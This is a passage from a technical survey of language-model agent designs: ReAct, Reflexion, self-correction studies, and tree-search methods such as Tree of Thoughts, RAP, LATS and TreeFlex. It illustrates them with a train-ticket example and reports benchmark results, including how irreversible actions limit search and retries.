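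$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The agent then has a record of its actions and their results, but perhaps not of its reasons. If it ruled out an option in its reasoning at step three, it may have to do so again at step ten. We cannot measure how much native reasoning contributes by putting placebo thoughts in a prompt, so Verma and colleagues' question about thoughts remains open for current models.

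### The loop on a train journey

In the train journey, the first ticket is cheaper through junction A, but only the route through junction B fits the budget, and one booking tool is down. A ReAct agent might begin with the thought that A is cheaper, call the broken tool and get an error message. With that message in its context, the agent decides to try the other tool and buys the 10-euro ticket to A. There it sees that the onward fare is 70 euros, and it has 50 left. It can keep observing its situation accurately until it reaches the program's step limit, but no available action will get it to the destination.

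The loop lets the agent try to recover from the broken tool, which it could not do with a single call or an unconditional plan. Whether it recovers depends on the model, as the knife game showed, and on whether the mistake can be reversed.

The loop has a smaller effect on variety of means. The agent can try as many routes as it has steps, but the loop has no mechanism for proposing new routes or detecting repeated ones. PaLM-540B often repeated itself or stopped after two searches. A better model will find more alternatives in the same loop, and training can encourage this.

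ReAct may look ahead even less than ReWOO, whose planner writes out the later steps before the first one runs. A ReAct agent could estimate the onward fares in a thought and choose B, but nothing in the loop requires such a thought, and the program runs whichever command the model writes. The prompt in *DeReAct* even tells the model "Do NOT plan multiple steps ahead." That is reasonable advice when the next observation may overturn any plan and a wrong step does little harm, but an agent that follows it at the ticket counter can compare only the prices of the first tickets.

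## Reflexion: learning from failed attempts through written notes

A ReAct agent that has bought the wrong ticket may understand its mistake but have no action left to undo it. A Reflexion agent can start the task again with a note on its mistake. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as reinforcement learning in words. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's parameters, the method changes only what the model reads.

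### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components. The actor makes the attempt, and it can be a ReAct agent or a model that reasons without tools. The evaluator scores the finished attempt. The reflection model, a language model with its own prompt, reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, then writes a short account of the mistake and what to do differently.

```
memory = empty
repeat until an attempt succeeds or the attempts run out:
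    reset the task
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if the attempt failed:
        note = reflect(trajectory, score, memory)
        add note to memory and keep only the latest few
```

If $m_k$ stands for the notes available in attempt $k$, the agent chooses its actions from

$$\pi(a_t \mid m_k, c_t).$$

The context $c_t$ starts over with each attempt, so the agent keeps only its notes. Shinn and colleagues usually stored one to three notes because models at the time could not accept long inputs.

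The score is often just success or failure, which does not identify the action that caused a failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call identifying that action the credit assignment problem. Reflexion leaves this to the reflection model, and only the next attempt tests its diagnosis.

### Twelve attempts at a household task

Shinn and colleagues tested the design on the same 134 ALFWorld games that Yao and colleagues used, with GPT-3 running a ReAct loop. The game reports when a task is complete but not when an agent is stuck, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that ends an attempt if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions. This rule would have stopped the agent in the previous section that kept trying to clean a knife while away from the sink.

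In one game the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1 beside a lamp, and took the mug. It then looked for a lamp by trying to walk to desk 1, where it already was, so the game returned "Nothing happens." At desk 2, which had no lamp, it wrote that it had found one, then tried twice to switch it on. In its note the agent blamed the order of its search and added that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

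The diagnosis is doubtful because the mug and the lamp were on the same desk, so the order hardly mattered. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location, which helped only because the reset put everything back in the same place. The agent could also have walked back to desk 1 during the first attempt, and a better actor might have escaped the loop without a restart.

With notes, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts. Shinn and colleagues also ran a version that restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. They reported an advantage of 22 percentage points for the version with notes. This is good evidence that the notes helped more than extra attempts alone, at least for GPT-3 on this benchmark. But a game counts as solved if any of the 12 attempts succeeds, so the result is not comparable with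 the 71% that ReAct reached in 2022 with one attempt per game.

### What the notes add

Shinn and colleagues tested whether adding a written reflection helps an agent more than storing its most recent trajectory alone. They used 100 HotpotQA questions and gave the model the relevant Wikipedia passages so that searching would not affect the result. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 points. The model could read its failed reasoning in both cases, so the gain seems to come from spelling out what to change.

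For programming tasks, the agent writes up to six tests and runs them on its program. If any test fails, it writes a note and tries again. On HumanEval this solved 91% of the problems, a record at the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. To measure how much the tests and the notes each contributed, Shinn and colleagues translated 50 of the hardest problems into Rust and removed the tests and the notes one at a time.

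| Version, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| One program, no tests or notes | 60 |
| Notes without tests | 52 |
| Tests without notes | 60 |
| Tests and notes | 68 |

Without tests, the agent could not tell when to stop and made harmful changes to its programs. With tests but no notes, it detected errors but failed to fix them. Each 8-point difference represents only four problems, so the exact sizes are unreliable, although the pattern is plausible.

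On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced this to the tests the agent wrote for itself. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed all their tests were wrong, compared with only 1% on HumanEval. The agent submits these wrong programs because it stops once its tests pass. At that error rate, even an agent whose programs always ended up passing would score only about 84% on MBPP, little more than GPT-4 scored without Reflexion. When a program failed a test on MBPP, it was actually correct 59% of the time, and the agent then had to explain a mistake it had not made.

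How much the notes help also depends on the model that writes them. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

### Where the success signal comes from

A Reflexion agent can write a note about a failed attempt only after the failure has been detected. The method of detection varied considerably across the experiments.

| Signal | Example | Availability in ordinary use |
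|---|---|---|
| Oracle feedback | A program compares the agent's HotpotQA answer with the reference answer | Rare, because a user who had the answer would not need the agent |
| Executable tests | A program runs the agent's own tests on its code | Common in software, but the tests may be wrong |
| Rules | An attempt ends after repeated actions or more than 30 actions | Easy to add, but they detect an agent that is stuck rather than one that is mistaken |
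| Self-judgement | A language model reads the attempt and decides whether it succeeded | Always available, but the judge may make the same mistake as the agent |

The ALFWorld runs used both a rule and the game's own report of success. Some real tasks provide a similar signal, such as a booking confirmation, but many do not. In the HotpotQA runs, the agent never saw the correct answer, but it did learn after each attempt whether its answer was wrong. Even this helps, because the agent can rule out wrong answers and never risks changing a correct one.

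*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts feedback as new evidence only if it comes from outside the model's own reasoning. A second model call that reviews the first has no new evidence if it reads the same record. The handbook also warns against giving an agent hidden test results during an experiment if it won't have them in actual use, because the experiment then measures a supervised version of the agent. Tests that the model writes itself are only partly independent of its reasoning. The model decides what to test, so it can repeat its misunderstanding of the task, but running the code gives a result that the model did not produce.

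### The dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside feedback. The same model writes an answer, criticises it, and rewrites it based on the criticism, for up to four rounds. Unlike Reflexion, which restarts a task in an environment, Self-Refine revises a piece of text.

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks and reported large gains on most of them. When GPT-4 wrote dialogue replies, its preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, though GPT-4 was also the judge. Specific feedback mattered a great deal in some tasks. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

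Maths was the exception, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 not improving at all. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. The gain grew to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this difference directly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, the program stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference answer, while in the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA without search.

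| Model and benchmark | First answer | Corrected with oracle feedback | Corrected twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell without it. The worst case, GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, shows how misleading oracle results can be. In a multiple-choice test, a model that learns its answer is wrong can pick another option. Without that information, asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems often made it switch from the right option to a wrong one that also seemed relevant. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and all of them lowered accuracy.

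Huang and colleagues also objected to one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The requirement to include all of them was clear only in the feedback step, not in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated it in the first prompt, the initial answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. Refining these answers lowered coverage to 75.1%.

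The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that models could not reliably detect errors in their own mathematical reasoning, and that an outside signal helped. By contrast, a model asked to make a reply more engaging can do so without first finding an error. For Reflexion, the criticism applies to the HotpotQA results, which used the reference answers, but not in the same way to HumanEval, where the agent ran its own tests. Huang and colleagues recommend code execution as a source of feedback.

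### Newer models without outside feedback

A formula in Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, helps to explain why the same habit of revising can help one model and harm another. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,R - p\,H.$$

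An oracle that stops the process at the first correct answer sets $H$ to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Without an oracle, an accurate model has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, got 79.5% of its first answers right on GSM8K. It then repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its correct ones, for a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. If it had started at 95% with the same two rates, it would have lost about 1.6 points.

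Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three benchmarks each. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Some gains were very large, such as from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but that starting score is so low for school maths that some first answers may have been cut short or misread. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a text, all five wordings of the request for a second pass lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least.

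The results are better when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and every other model improved too. Revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on two broader reasoning benchmarks. But Haiku got worse at Codenames, a word game with no clear way to check a clue. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

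Huang and colleagues were therefore right to say "yet", but Stav and colleagues' study does not show how much of the gain comes from finding errors. The second pass also gives the model more time to work on the problem, and the study did not test whether spending the same effort on the first answer would help as much.

Reasoning models often review their answers without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how eight of these models reflected on their answers to maths problems after first reaching one. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and together they raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training on texts with more reflection helped mainly by improving the first answer. These figures exclude corrections made before the first answer, so they probably understate how much the models correct themselves.

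Models may also find it harder to see an error when it is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in someone else's text. The blind-spot rate is, roughly, the share of errors that a model would correct for others but leaves in its own work. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this rate averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct the errors, so Reflexion may benefit from presenting a failed attempt as a text to review, labelled as failed, even though the second call adds no other evidence.

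However, a model that knows its attempt failed may still not work out why. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and could not copy a published question. Other model calls judged the results, and the tested model then wrote itself advice about each failure and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but about 81% of the classified failures repeated the same category of mistake, such as copying a known question.

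The notes barely changed which mistakes the models made. Among second attempts that failed, 88.8% repeated the original type of failure when the model retried without advice, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% when it had advice. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately with human graders, but this experiment is closer to Reflexion than most tests of self-correction because the model knew it had failed.

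### Training a model to recover

Developers can use reflection to produce training data, so that the finished agent does not need notes. In *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an agent makes several attempts at each training task, and a second model uses feedback from the environment to try to repair the failed ones. The agent then trains on its own successes and the repaired attempts that succeed. On ALFWorld, training a Llama-2 agent on its own successes raised its success rate from 8.9% to 37.3%, and adding the repaired attempts raised it by another 14.1 points. In the final test, the agent used neither the second model nor feedback on whether it had succeeded.

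In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to recover from errors during a task. They built 557 simulated services and made the tools fail occasionally, modelling the errors on 24,510 collected from real tool use. Nine language models attempted the tasks. An analysing model then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote recovery rules, each linking a recurring mistake to a better action.

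Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to follow these rules. They reset a failed task to just before the first mistake, showed the model the relevant rule and let it continue. They kept the continuations that succeeded and deleted the rule from the training example, so the model learned to act as if it had read the rule. In other examples, the model restarted the whole task or received a correction from a simulated user. A final stage of reinforcement learning included some faulty tool results.

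The table compares this with Reflexion and with EnvScaler, which trains the same model in many simulated environments but does not train it in recovery. The second column gives the average over tests with faulty tool results or difficult user behaviour.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Five tool-use benchmarks | Tests with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained for these tasks | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| With Reflexion | 44.7 | 13.7 |
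| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Reflexion helped the small model a little overall, but it lowered the score on VitaBench, which includes delivery tasks, from 11.4% to 6.8%. Training helped far more. Some of that gain comes from general practice with tools, as EnvScaler's scores show, and Agent-Reflex also had additional environments to learn from. Removing one part of the training at a time gives better evidence about reflection. Removing the examples that continue from just before an error lowered the score on one set of disturbed tasks from 45.9 to 41.3, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Even the full version scored only 38.4 on that benchmark with faulty tools, compared with 62.1 with working ones.

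### A second journey

In the train example, a Reflexion agent might begin as the ReAct agent did and end up at junction A, unable to afford the onward fare. It keeps requesting the onward ticket until the rule for repeated actions ends the attempt. It could then write an excellent note, explaining that the fare from A is too high and that it should go through B and use the second booking tool. On the next attempt, the agent pays 30 euros to reach B and 20 for the onward train, and arrives with 10 euros left.

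This works only if somebody returns the agent to the starting station with 60 euros. A programmer can often reset a task by restoring the earlier files, but nobody can undo the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket or unsend an email. Reflexion helps the agent recover between attempts, while recovery within an attempt still depends on the actor. The agent also needs a signal that the attempt failed, a record that contains the cause, and a second task similar enough for the lesson to apply. If the train through B has sold out in the meantime, following the note leads to another failure. Notes could still help the next traveller on the same route, but the first traveller would bear the loss.

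On the second trip the agent has a little lookahead. It rejects the cheaper ticket because of a fare it would have to pay later, so the note works as a world model for the part of the railway the agent has already seen. The agent has no information about the onward fare from B. If that fare had been 40 euros, the agent would have needed a third set of 60 euros to try anything else.

Variety of means improves if the agent uses its notes to avoid routes that have failed. But the model still has to think of an alternative, and it can lose earlier warnings because its memory is small. With five junctions and room for three notes, the agent may forget the first dead end by the time it finds the fourth, unless it copies the warning into a newer note.

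## Tree search: comparing several courses of action

A Reflexion agent has to finish a bad attempt before it can start over and try something else. In tree search, the scaffold keeps several unfinished lines of action or reasoning, scores them and continues with the most promising. If that line goes badly, the scaffold can return to an earlier point and continue from there.

The tree records what the agent has considered so far. Each node is a state, and each branch is an action that leads to a child node. The root is the starting state, and a leaf is a node without children. The search also needs a scorer to rate the nodes, often the language model itself.

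Tree-search designs differ most in how they determine the result of an action. Tree of Thoughts searches over reasoning, so an action only adds a line of text. RAP (reasoning via planning) has the model predict the result. LATS takes the action and observes the result.

### Searching over partial reasoning

The year after ReAct appeared, its first author led a study of search over reasoning, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). *Tree of Thoughts* tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

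Each node holds the equations so far and the numbers left over. GPT-4 proposes several next equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates the chance of reaching 24 from each node as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", by trying a few combinations or checking whether the numbers are too small, as 1, 2 and 3 are. The program keeps the five best nodes and repeats the process until it has three equations. This is called breadth-first search because it extends all the surviving nodes together.

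On 100 fairly hard rounds of the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its steps in one go and 74% with tree search. About 60% of the attempts without search had already failed after the first equation. Like the cheap ticket in the train journey, a bad first equation looks harmless but leaves no way to reach the goal. In the Game of 24, however, the player can cross it out.

The gains depended on the model and the task. GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games with the same search. On school maths, where GPT-4 already got 86% right by reasoning step by step, a simple version of the search raised accuracy to 90%.

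Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on five-by-five crosswords, using depth-first search, which follows one series of answers until it looks hopeless and then goes back a step. GPT-4 filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 15.6% without search, and completed 4 of 20 puzzles. When the program could not go back, the share of correct words fell to 20%.

In the crosswords, a scoring mistake could also lead the program to reject a correct grid. GPT-4, for example, took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from discarding branches that GPT-4 considered impossible, the search came across the correct solution to three puzzles it had otherwise missed. But it also spent more time on hopeless branches, and the share of correct words fell to 41.5%.

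### Imagining the next state

Adding a line to a calculation has no side effects, whereas most agents act on something outside the text. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, proposed RAP as a way to search over actions without performing them. The same language model plays two parts, with a different prompt for each:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c) \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, c')$$

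With prompt $c$, the model proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. With prompt $c'$, it acts as a world model and predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$. It can then repeat these two steps from the predicted state until it reaches the end of an imagined plan.

One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks into given stacks. The program lists the legal moves, and the model predicts how each one changes the stacks. A move's score combines the probability the model assigns to it with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. In one puzzle, putting the orange block on the red one immediately met part of the goal but blocked the rest. The model made this mistake when it wrote a single plan. RAP also made it in its first few rounds, but then tried other moves and found a plan that worked.

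The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the smallest number of moves that solves them.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 written plans | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds of search | 100 | 88 | 42 |

With search, a much weaker model did better than GPT-4 without it. Part of the gain probably comes from the list of legal moves and the count of goal conditions, which the written plans did not have. Blocks also follow a few simple rules, so their next state is easy to predict. In a harder test with the larger Llama-2 70B, RAP solved 74% of the six-move puzzles but only 9% of those that needed twelve.

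RAP has full lookahead because its predictions about later moves determine the first move. It is also open-loop, since the model gets no feedback from real blocks.

### The six operations of LATS

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, put a ReAct agent inside a search tree and added the written notes of Reflexion. Like RAP, LATS uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that gave the Go program AlphaGo its lookahead. Each node holds the task and all the actions and observations that led to it. The program repeats six operations:

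1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest selection score, then to that node's best child, until it reaches a leaf.
2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions at the leaf, usually five. The environment carries out each one and returns an observation, and each result becomes a new node.
3. Evaluation: the model reads each new node, including the observation, and scores its progress towards the goal.
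4. Simulation: the program moves to the best new node, expands that, and continues in the same way until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: the program uses the outcome to update the value of every node on the path.
6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes a note about the mistake. Both the agent and the scorer read the note in later rounds.

The search stops at the first success or when it runs out of attempts. Zhou and colleagues allowed 50 attempts on HotpotQA and 30 on WebShop.

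The evaluation combines two numbers:

$$V(s) = \lambda\, LM(s) + (1-\lambda)\, SC(s)$$

$LM(s)$ is the model's own score. $SC(s)$ is higher if the model proposed the same action several times, because repeated proposals tend to be more accurate. Zhou and colleagues weighted the two equally on HotpotQA and weighted $LM(s)$ more heavily on WebShop, with $\lambda = 0.8$.

Selection has to balance lines that have gone well against lines that the program has barely tried. Its score for a node $s$ with parent $p$ is

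$$UCT(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $N$ counts visits. The name stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The second term is large when the program has visited a node much less often than its parent, and the weight $w$ determines how much this matters.

In the train journey, the agent can afford the route through junction B but not the one through junction A. Suppose that LATS searches in a copy of the railway that it can reset, and that an unfinished journey earns partial credit. Seven attempts have gone to A and stopped there with 50 euros left, and the value of that leg is 0.6. Three have gone to B and stopped because the agent kept calling the broken booking tool, and the value of that leg is 0.5. The starting station therefore has 10 visits. With $w = 1$,

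$$UCT(A) = 0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{7}} \approx 1.17 \qquad\qquad UCT(B) = 0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{3}} \approx 1.38.$$

The program therefore tries B again, although A has the higher value so far. If $w$ were below about 0.33, it would try A for an eighth time instead.

Suppose the agent now uses the working tool and completes the journey, which earns a reward of 1. Backpropagation averages this with the three earlier visits:

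$$V(B) = \frac{3 \times 0.5 + 1}{4} = 0.625.$$

B now has a higher value than A, but the update has no effect here because LATS stops when it succeeds. After a failure or a partial success, the search continues and uses the updated values in the next round.

### Simulated steps that really happen

LATS sends every command to the environment and uses the actual response, whereas in RAP the model predicts what would happen. The word "simulation" is therefore misleading for LATS. Running the commands avoids prediction errors, but it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

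Zhou and colleagues consider the ability to return to earlier steps a mild requirement. They argue that for many language tasks, a program can do this by pasting the earlier text into the context. That works for HotpotQA, because searching Wikipedia doesn't change it. But pasting restores only the text the model reads. If an agent sends an email and the program then restores the earlier context, the email stays sent but the agent has no record of it, so it may well send it again.

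Expansion makes the problem worse because it tries several actions from the same state. If an agent tries five versions of a message to a customer, the customer receives all five. If one branch deletes a file, the other branches continue as though the file still existed. In WebShop each attempt can end in a purchase, which is harmless because the shop is simulated, but a real customer could end up with 29 unwanted purchases.

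Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that not every environment lets an agent return to an earlier state, though they list programming, WebShop and ALFWorld among those that do. A program can easily restore a folder of code or restart a text game. On a real railway, the agent could not undo a trip on route A to try route B. RAP could compare both routes without spending money, but it would have to guess the fares.

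LATS has lookahead if it searches in a copy of the environment and then acts once in the real one. The trials then serve as predictions, and the agent can avoid the ticket to A. If LATS searches in the real environment, it learns that a step was bad only after taking it. This is a fast form of recovery, and it works only for mistakes the agent can undo.

### Results with GPT-3.5

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest. On 100 HotpotQA questions, ReAct answered 32% correctly, Reflexion 51% and LATS 63%. These results rely on oracle feedback. LATS used far more computation than a single ReAct attempt.

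In Zhou and colleagues' test on 50 WebShop requests, ReAct made a fully correct purchase 32% of the time, counting the best of 30 attempts. Reflexion reached 35% and LATS 38%. Three percentage points on 50 requests is one or two purchases, so the ranking is uncertain. The gap was wider in the average score, which gives credit for partial matches. LATS scored 75.9 and Reflexion 64.2. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for web tasks had a lower average score than LATS, at 67.5, but made a fully correct purchase more often, 45% of the time. LATS's search seems to have been better at finding near matches than exact ones.

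For programming, each action was a complete program, and its reward was the share of model-written tests it passed. LATS solved 83.8% of HumanEval with GPT-3.5, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, where LATS solved 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%.

Zhou and colleagues then changed one part of LATS at a time on HotpotQA.

| Version of LATS | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63 |
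| Without written reflections | 58 |
| With depth-first search, which has no selection formula or backpropagation | 42 |
| Without the model's scores | 37 |

The model's scores mattered most. Without them, the search has to rely on the outcomes of finished attempts, which are rare and often show only success or failure. Reflections added only 5 points to the search, whereas Reflexion led ReAct by 19 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection help with many of the same questions.

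Zhou and colleagues report inconsistent results for Tree of Thoughts, which they extended with ReAct's actions and gave the same 50 attempts and five candidates per step as LATS. Two of their tables list its accuracy as 39%, and two others list it as 49%. One of the latter also lists 39% for 30 attempts, so the first two tables may show the 30-attempt result by mistake. LATS's lead could therefore be 24 points or 14. In the table above, LATS with depth-first search, at 42%, beats this version of Tree of Thoughts only if the lower figure is correct.

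Searching over actions also did not always improve on searching over reasoning. Tree of Thoughts answered 55% of the questions correctly when it reasoned from memory, above both figures for the version that could search Wikipedia. RAP fell from 60% to 54% when it could search Wikipedia.

### Searching through websites

A web page offers far more possible actions than a text game. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested search on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks that use working copies of shops, forums and other sites. They hosted the copies themselves, so the agents never acted on live sites.

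The program uses best-first search, which always continues from the highest-scoring state it has saved. The model suggests a next action 20 times, and the program tries the five most common suggestions. GPT-4o then looks at screenshots and gives a score of 1 if it judges that the agent has succeeded, 0.5 if the agent is on the right track and 0 if it has failed. The program averages 20 of these scores. After examining up to 20 states, it commits to the best one.

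One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the homepage and could not find the second. With search, it tried other pages, backed out of those that didn't help and found the second product.

Search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. These agents could take at most five actions in their final trajectory. Allowing 30 actions without search gave only 19.8% on VisualWebArena, so a longer loop helped much less than comparing alternatives. Even with search, success rates were far below the human rates of 89% on VisualWebArena and 78% on WebArena.

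Koh and colleagues tested what the gain depended on, using 200 of the tasks. The agent solved 24.5% without search, 32% when it compared results only one action deep, and 37% when it searched up to five actions deep. More than half of the improvement came from trying the next action before committing to it, without looking further ahead. The scorer mattered as much. Success fell from 37% to 28.5% with a single judgement per state instead of 20, and rose to 43.5% with the benchmark's own success signal as the scorer.

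To return to a saved state, the program resets the whole site and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed. Repeating these steps makes the search slow. Koh and colleagues also warn that in real use a program would have to keep the search from taking actions such as placing an order.

### Handling actions that cannot be undone

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search that separates safe actions from destructive ones. Scrolling, opening a menu or following a link counts as safe. Any action that changes data on the server or in the browser's storage counts as destructive, and the search postpones it while safe actions still look useful.

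The program has to guess which actions are destructive. Before a click, it checks whether the target is a button and whether the label suggests something harmless, such as "search" or "refresh". Afterwards, it checks the requests the browser sent. Requests to fetch data are usually safe, but requests to submit or delete data probably are not. If the action appears destructive, the program discards all earlier states and makes the current one the new root, so the search cannot return to a page that has since changed.

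The second check protects the search tree but not the user, because the program detects a submitted form only after the order has gone through. Postponing risky actions helps more, if the agent can learn what it needs to know from safe ones. A traveller who can look up every fare online should do that before buying anything, but in the train example the onward fares are visible only at the junctions.

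Dihan and colleagues also address the lack of variety in the actions a model proposes. A model that proposes five actions may propose the same one in five different forms. Their program varies how much of the history the model sees for each proposal, then merges the duplicates. With GPT-4o, the complete system solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks, far more than the 19.2% solved by Koh and colleagues' system. But Dihan and colleagues also list an agent that reached 45.7% without tree search, so the search method probably explains only part of the difference.

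For software tasks, engineers can try to make more actions reversible. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how common coding agents restore earlier files but leave running programs as they were, so the two no longer match. Replaying every earlier action fixes this, but takes longer the deeper the search goes. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves files, running programs and the affected data on remote services together, even if a service offers no way to save its own state. Each branch of a search can then work in a separate copy. This could let an agent undo deleting a record or placing a test order, but not sending an email that somebody has already read.

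### An agent that steers its own search

In all of these systems, a fixed rule determines where to search next. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) let the model choose instead. They argue that scoring each node separately misses how a discovery in one line of work can change the usefulness of another.

The model alternates between two roles. In the first, it receives the task and a short summary of every saved node, chooses one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program then restores the files as they were at that node. In the second role, the model receives only the path that led to the node, and it works on the instruction with the usual tools until it saves a new node or proposes a solution. The model then accepts the solution or moves elsewhere in the tree, with a limit of ten such moves.

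Li and colleagues trained small models to do this with reinforcement learning. Every choice in a successful search earns the same reward, apart from minor penalties, and the training doesn't favour any particular shape of tree. They compared TreeFlex with ReAct and with FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require evidence from several documents, a trained 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% correctly with TreeFlex, 41.5% with ReAct and 42.8% with FoldAgent. On SWE-bench Verified, a 9-billion-parameter model fixed 54.9% of the software problems with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent.

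To get these results, TreeFlex made about 30 searches and page requests per research question, compared with 5 for ReAct and 13 for FoldAgent, and took an average of 29 minutes per software repair, compared with 6 for FoldAgent. Some of the extra searching clearly found new material. A single TreeFlex attempt at a question read about a third of the documents that contained the evidence, as many as eight separate ReAct attempts read between them. TreeFlex's advantage came mainly from the harder questions. It answered 42% of the medium ones and 13.4% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 28.5% and 3.9% for ReAct. Both answered more than 90% of the easy ones correctly.

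FoldAgent scored low on software repair partly because of its prompt. The untrained model almost never opened a branch when given that prompt. With a better prompt that Li and colleagues wrote, the untrained model solved 49.5% of the tasks, close to the 51.1% that an untrained TreeFlex agent solved.

It is also unclear how much the tree itself contributes. Training raised TreeFlex's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the share of attempts in which the agent went back to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. The trained model may have made fewer mistakes that it needed to undo. It may also have gained more from the short, tidy context the tree provides than from the chance to go back. Li and colleagues did not test these two effects separately, and they trained each version only once.

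## What looking ahead adds, and how accurate the predictions must be

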